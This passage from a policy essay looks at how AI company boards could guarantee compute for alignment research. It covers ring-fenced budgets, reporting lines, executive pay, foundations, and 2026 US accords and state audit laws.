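The two companies with the strongest locks received the highest grades. But Google DeepMind was only a third of a grade behind them and a full grade ahead of xAI, so the gap between companies without locks was larger than the gap between the best of them and OpenAI. Even if the grades had nothing to do with locks, the two locked companies would take the top two of five places by chance one time in ten.

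The grades are also weak evidence of how companies allocate research resources. The panel looks at areas such as risk assessments, published safety policies and whistleblower protection, all of which a company can improve without giving its alignment researchers more compute. No company, with or without a lock, scored above a D in the category closest to long-horizon alignment research, which covers plans for controlling much more capable systems. A better comparison would use the share of each company's research compute that goes to alignment, but Anthropic seems to be the only one that has published anything close to that figure.

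Even with good figures, the lock's effect would be hard to isolate, because the same people chose both the lock and the research. Suppose a company with neither worried founders nor a lock spends 2 per cent of its compute on alignment, worried founders add 3 percentage points, and a lock adds 1. If only worried founders create locks, the locked companies will spend 6 per cent. An observer might credit the lock with the whole 4-point difference, although it caused only 1 point of it.

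Separating the founders' influence from that of the legal structure would require companies that have one without the other. DeepMind comes closest to having worried founders and no legal lock, since its founders asked for one and Alphabet refused. If its alignment team received about as large a share of compute as Anthropic's, that would suggest the founders matter more than the legal structure, though Alphabet's wealth would still complicate the comparison. The old Danish foundations are the opposite case, because their locks have outlived their founders. But there, too, a few companies dominate, with Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk accounting for most of the stock market value of Denmark's foundation-owned companies. Thomsen acknowledged in a 2013 paper that such small numbers may call for case studies instead of statistics.

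A company that changed its mission lock but kept the same research leaders would be more informative. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it restructured and Altman, Chen and Pachocki stayed in their posts. Its records could show whether alignment's share of compute rose or fell over the following year, but the company has not published that share for the period before or after the restructuring.

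## What would let a board reach the research budget?

OpenAI's directors could ask tomorrow how alignment's share of compute has changed since the restructuring. To set that share and keep managers to it, they would need four things:

- a defined quantity, so that everyone can tell whether the company has delivered it;
- a measurement that managers don't control;
- someone with the right to object, who can tell the directors about a shortfall without a manager's permission;
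- a sanction smaller than dismissal, which directors would be willing to use over a few thousand chips.

OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge had none of these.

The size of the sanction matters because directors won't use one that does more harm than it repairs. If dismissing a chief executive does 100 units of harm and repairs half the original harm, the original harm must exceed 200 units to justify the dismissal. If delaying a new training run for a week did 2 units of harm and also repaired half the original harm, the threshold would fall to 4 units.

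AI companies already accept funding tied to milestones in their dealings with suppliers. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached specified milestones, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If a milestone slips, the money comes later, and nobody has to lose their job. A board could similarly release money for the next big training run only once the alignment teams had received their chips.

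### A ring-fenced compute budget

A ring-fenced budget is a reserve that managers can't move without someone else's consent. A board that wanted one for alignment research could adopt a clause like this, in which "the Committee" is a safety committee of directors:

> 1. Each quarter, the Company must deliver at least 3 per cent of its Total Compute to Protected Research, with at least a quarter of that amount in each month.
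> 2. Total Compute means all AI computing capacity that the Company owns, rents or has others run on its behalf, including capacity that serves customers. The Company must count it in chip-hours, weighted by how fast each type of chip runs a test job that the Committee chooses.
> 3. Researchers may take up to half of the compute due to Protected Research on the newest chips that the Company uses for training, in blocks large enough for their approved experiments. They may study the Company's most capable models, including unreleased ones.
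> 4. No other job may interrupt Protected Research, except to contain a security incident. Time lost to an interruption, including work that researchers have to repeat, does not count as delivered.
> 5. Protected Research means work whose main purpose is to make future AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that no release planned for the next 18 months depends on. A panel of three researchers, two of them from outside the Company, decides what qualifies.
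> 6. Only the Committee may reduce the amount, for one quarter at a time and after hearing from the head of alignment research. It must record its reasons. Compute that researchers choose not to use carries forward for a year.
> 7. The Committee's own staff must measure delivery from the scheduler's logs. If the shortfall exceeds a tenth of the amount due, the Company may not start a training run costing more than $50 million until it has made up the difference.

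The reserve is a share of all compute because managers could shrink a narrower base. If the clause reserved 3 per cent of "research compute", a manager could reduce the reserve by moving experiments to a product team's account. Three per cent of Anthropic's spending on all compute in the first half of 2026 would have been about $270 million. The reserve would grow with the company. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. If nearly all of that is for compute and infrastructure, as it is for the company's commitments as a whole, the reserve would be worth roughly $2 billion that year.

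The weighting in paragraph 2 stops managers from meeting the quota with old, slow chips, and paragraph 4 stops launches from taking the time back. The 18-month test separates long-horizon work from the evaluations that a launch needs anyway. It will sometimes give odd results, since a method may prove useful sooner than expected. The panel could then let the project finish its current experiment before moving it to an ordinary budget.

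The clause meets all four conditions on paper, but managers could still get round it, most easily by moving people instead of chips. If 8 of the 20 researchers who can use the reserve spend three months on a launch, many of the chips will sit idle, and managers can say they made the compute available. The board would therefore have to protect the researchers' posts as well as the compute.

Managers could also shrink the reserve by moving capacity out of the total used to calculate it. A cloud company that sells an AI company's models may run them on its own machines, and lawyers could argue for months over whether it does so on the AI company's behalf. If a fifth of all capacity moved to such a partner and stopped counting, the reserve would fall from 3 per cent to 2.4 per cent of all capacity.

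Or they could accept the reserve and choose who spends it. A head of alignment research who preferred short, publishable studies could fill the reserve with projects that all satisfied the panel. The minimum might also become a maximum, if managers who had once given alignment 4 per cent in a good quarter decided they now owed it only 3.

Waivers are probably the greatest weakness. Every launch feels decisive to the people running it, and part-time directors will find it hard to refuse a chief executive who says a competitor is about to pull ahead. Four one-quarter waivers in a row would abolish the reserve for a year. A limit of two in any eight quarters would help, though it would also prevent the committee from granting a third when it had a good reason to.

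The clause would also be expensive. At the rate Anthropic earned from serving customers in early 2026, $270 million of compute could have brought in as much as $1.8 billion in sales. If only a third of the reserve was going to promising research, the other $180 million would have bought little. The right amount will also change. A discovery might justify spending 6 per cent for two years, which a floor of 3 per cent wouldn't guarantee. Letting unused compute carry forward at least removes the temptation to run pointless jobs at the end of a quarter.

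How hard the clause is to change depends on its legal form. A board majority can repeal a resolution at the next meeting, while changing a charter takes a shareholder vote. A reasonable compromise would put the reserve, the panel and the limit on waivers in the charter, and let the committee reset the percentage every two years.

### A research head who answers to directors

The head of alignment research could report to a board committee as well as to the chief executive. The committee would approve her appointment, pay and dismissal, and would meet her every quarter without other managers present. She could show the committee the requests that managers had refused.

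Internal auditors, employees who check their own company's records and controls, often work under a similar arrangement. The best-known example of its value is WorldCom, an American telephone company. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, was investigating suspicious accounting entries when the finance chief asked her to postpone the work. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee, and WorldCom soon admitted to misstating $3.8 billion of expenses. But Cooper could point to accounting rules, while a research head who complains about a refused request can usually offer only her own judgment that the project was worth the chips.

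A direct line to the board can also make people more cautious about what they report. In an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) found that the auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than to management, and so gave the committee lower estimates of the risk. Because a formal warning to directors is a serious step, a research head may prefer to raise a shortage quietly with a colleague.

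Banks provide more encouraging evidence. Since the 2008 financial crisis, American rules have required the largest banks to have a chief risk officer who reports both to the chief executive and to a risk committee of the board. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that during the crisis, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management, based partly on the risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Groups that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses.

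Neither study proves that the reporting line caused the better results, because a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. A bank also finds out within a few years whether its risk officer was right, but an AI company may not. A reporting line is only useful while someone holds the risk officer's post. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, and it failed in March 2023.

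A reporting line to the board gives someone the right to object, but it doesn't define how much compute the research should get, provide an independent measurement of how much it does get, or set a penalty for falling short. The head of alignment research wants the same chips as everyone else, whereas a bank's risk officer doesn't compete with the traders for funds, so directors would be right to discount some of what she told them. They would be better off if she made the case for the research and someone else measured how much compute it received.

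### Staff, pay and published figures

Two or three technical staff could do the counting for a committee. They could compare the ranking of projects with the scheduler's logs, list the requests that were refused, and talk to team leads who had stopped making requests. OpenAI's SSC doesn't appear to have such staff. The committee should hire them itself, because an analyst on loan from the business might expect to return to a manager whose figures she had questioned. Not For Private Gain points out that the agreement under which OpenAI's business supplies the nonprofit with personnel isn't public.

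A board could use executive pay as the small sanction, withholding part of the bonus for launches if the alignment teams had not received their compute. The board can measure compute delivery accurately, whereas a bonus for alignment results would run into the measurement problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

Such a penalty would influence a research head more than a founder. For an Anthropic founder whose stake was worth around $27 billion when the shares began trading, a lost $5 million bonus would equal about 0.02 per cent of that stake. The plan would also need independent directors to run it. OpenAI agreed in its restructuring to have a compensation committee of only independent directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that one exists.

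A company could also publish the share of compute that goes to long-horizon alignment research. Anthropic's figure of about 6 per cent of research compute for all safety work came from a sample week, and such a figure can vary greatly with the week chosen. If a team received 10 per cent of research compute in seven ordinary weeks and 2 per cent in the six weeks around a launch, its average for the quarter would be 6.3 per cent, but a sample week would give either 10 or 2. A useful report would cover the whole quarter, keep the same definitions from year to year, and give both the compute that managers allocated and the compute that researchers received.

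Publishing the percentage of research resources that goes to alignment would let journalists, employees and shareholders object to it. Bad publicity is a mild sanction, but managers notice it. Publishing the figure would also tempt them to relabel product work as alignment, so someone outside the company would need to check it. Competitors would learn little from a percentage, so secrecy is a weak reason not to publish it.

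### Money outside the company's budget

If managers won't pay for long-horizon research, another funder might, such as the OpenAI Foundation, which has promised $25 billion for health and for protection against the dangers of AI. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) noted that the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, gave no period for spending the money. If the Foundation spent $1 billion every year, as it plans to in the first, spending it all would take 25 years.

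The Foundation's board directs this money, and most of its members also direct the business. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves the company's interests, and said in 2025 that there was no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for profit". The two delays that the SSC's chair has since described in court are some evidence that the nonprofit has done so, but they concerned releases, not grants.

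The Foundation could pay for alignment research. One of its four grant areas, led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, is "AI resilience", and research on controlling advanced systems would fit that name reasonably well. But such grants might replace the company's own spending. Not For Private Gain raises this worry about RAISE US, a charity that helps workers adapt to AI. The Foundation became a founding partner, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seemed to be contributing from their businesses. If the Foundation gave $200 million for alignment research and OpenAI's managers then cut $150 million from theirs, the field would gain only $50 million, and it would lose research with the best access to OpenAI's models.

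Anthropic announced its own fund in October 2026. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent that the company's value rises above a baseline. At the closing price on 20 November, 5 per cent of Anthropic was worth about $80 billion. Selling a hundredth of that stake would cover the reserve of $270 million per half-year for about 18 months.

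But Anthropic doesn't seem to intend the fund for this. It explained that safety and interpretability research has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", so it keeps that work inside the company. Its examples for the fund were large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps including workers who lose out to AI. The fund could donate to a nonprofit that does alignment research, but long-horizon work at Anthropic itself would still have to compete for chips as usual.

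The fund is also less independent than its name suggests. Anthropic wholly owns it as a limited liability company, so the people who run Anthropic presumably control it, unless the company has given that power to someone else. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, says that the fund doesn't have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take all the money back. An ordinary private foundation, by contrast, has to pay out 5 per cent of its assets a year.

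The day after the announcement, Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported that the company had not disclosed how it would govern the fund, who could receive money, or when. The formula for adding shares was also unclear. If Anthropic's value tripled, the board could add 4 per cent if the company measures each 50 per cent rise from the previous one, or 8 per cent if it measures them all from the original baseline. The additions are at the board's discretion, so nobody outside the company would have grounds to object if it added nothing.

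Even a generous and independent fund can't buy everything that alignment researchers need. At the prices Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's chips, $50 million would rent between about 7,600 and 15,300 chips for a quarter, if a cloud company had them to spare. That is enough for ambitious experiments on models that anyone can download. But researchers would still need a company's permission to work on its newest model. The company may refuse because it fears theft, because its training records would help a competitor, or because the findings might embarrass it.

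The OpenAI Foundation has an unusual way round this problem, because it could use its right to the business's models and other resources to request access for its grantees. The business might object that this right covers only the Foundation's own staff, not a university laboratory, but the Foundation's board would have the final say. Anthropic could just as easily attach access to its fund's grants, because it controls both, but it could also withdraw that access at any time.

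### The audit and committee rules of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

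A board would need people like these to oversee research allocation, but they have a different job. Under the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A company could pass that audit while spending nothing on research that pays off in 2032. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method.

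Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July. From 2028, companies that train the largest models and have revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* lists risk thresholds, security, incidents and internal governance among the framework's topics, but not research spending. Independent auditors must check every year that each company complies with its framework. According to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns. A team lead could use it to report a chip shortage, but the law doesn't require the company to treat a shortage as a safety problem.

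As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. Better auditors would help a board that had given them a compute reserve to check, but neither bill would create such a reserve.

Embedded evaluators, such as the four outside organisations now working inside OpenAI, come closest to the data. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that it will accept such evaluators unilaterally, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does. Embedded evaluators could read the scheduler's logs if the company agreed, but the announced task of those at OpenAI doesn't include how the company allocates its compute.

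| | Defined amount of research | Independent measurement | Who can object | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Of safety controls | Auditor and board committee | None specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Of compliance with the company's framework | Auditor, attorney general, and staff through an anonymous channel | Up to $3 million per violation |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, as introduced | No | Of safety practices | Certifying bodies and auditors | Loss of certification under SB 813 |
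| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | No | Of models, safeguards and monitoring | Evaluators | None announced |

These measures cover safety practices but not research allocation, because none of them sets an amount of research. A company could set one itself, for example by making a 3 per cent reserve one of its internal controls under the accord. The auditor could then check whether the control was working and report to the board committee. The signatories have also agreed to meet to develop common standards. If they all adopted the same reserve, keeping it would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. However, an agreement among competitors about how to use their capacity might raise questions under competition law.

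In Illinois, a company could write the reserve into its published framework, and the yearly audit might then cover it. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes an industry group's complaint that the law makes private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Auditors would find the reserve easier to check than most safety commitments, because counting chip-hours is much less subjective than deciding whether a safeguard is adequate.

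But the fine might be too small to protect the reserve. Moving 10,000 chips from an alignment team to a launch for six weeks would shift computing time worth $15 million to $30 million at Epoch AI's assumed prices, while the maximum penalty is $3 million per violation. A company could also amend its framework before taking the chips, as long as it published the change within 30 days.

OpenAI's response to an earlier law suggests that companies won't do this voluntarily. Under California's SB 53, passed in 2025, companies can be penalized for not following the frameworks they publish. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with that law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the company, calls it a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's existing safety policy. The new framework leaves out commitments including one to stop developing a model further once it reached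 critical capabilities.
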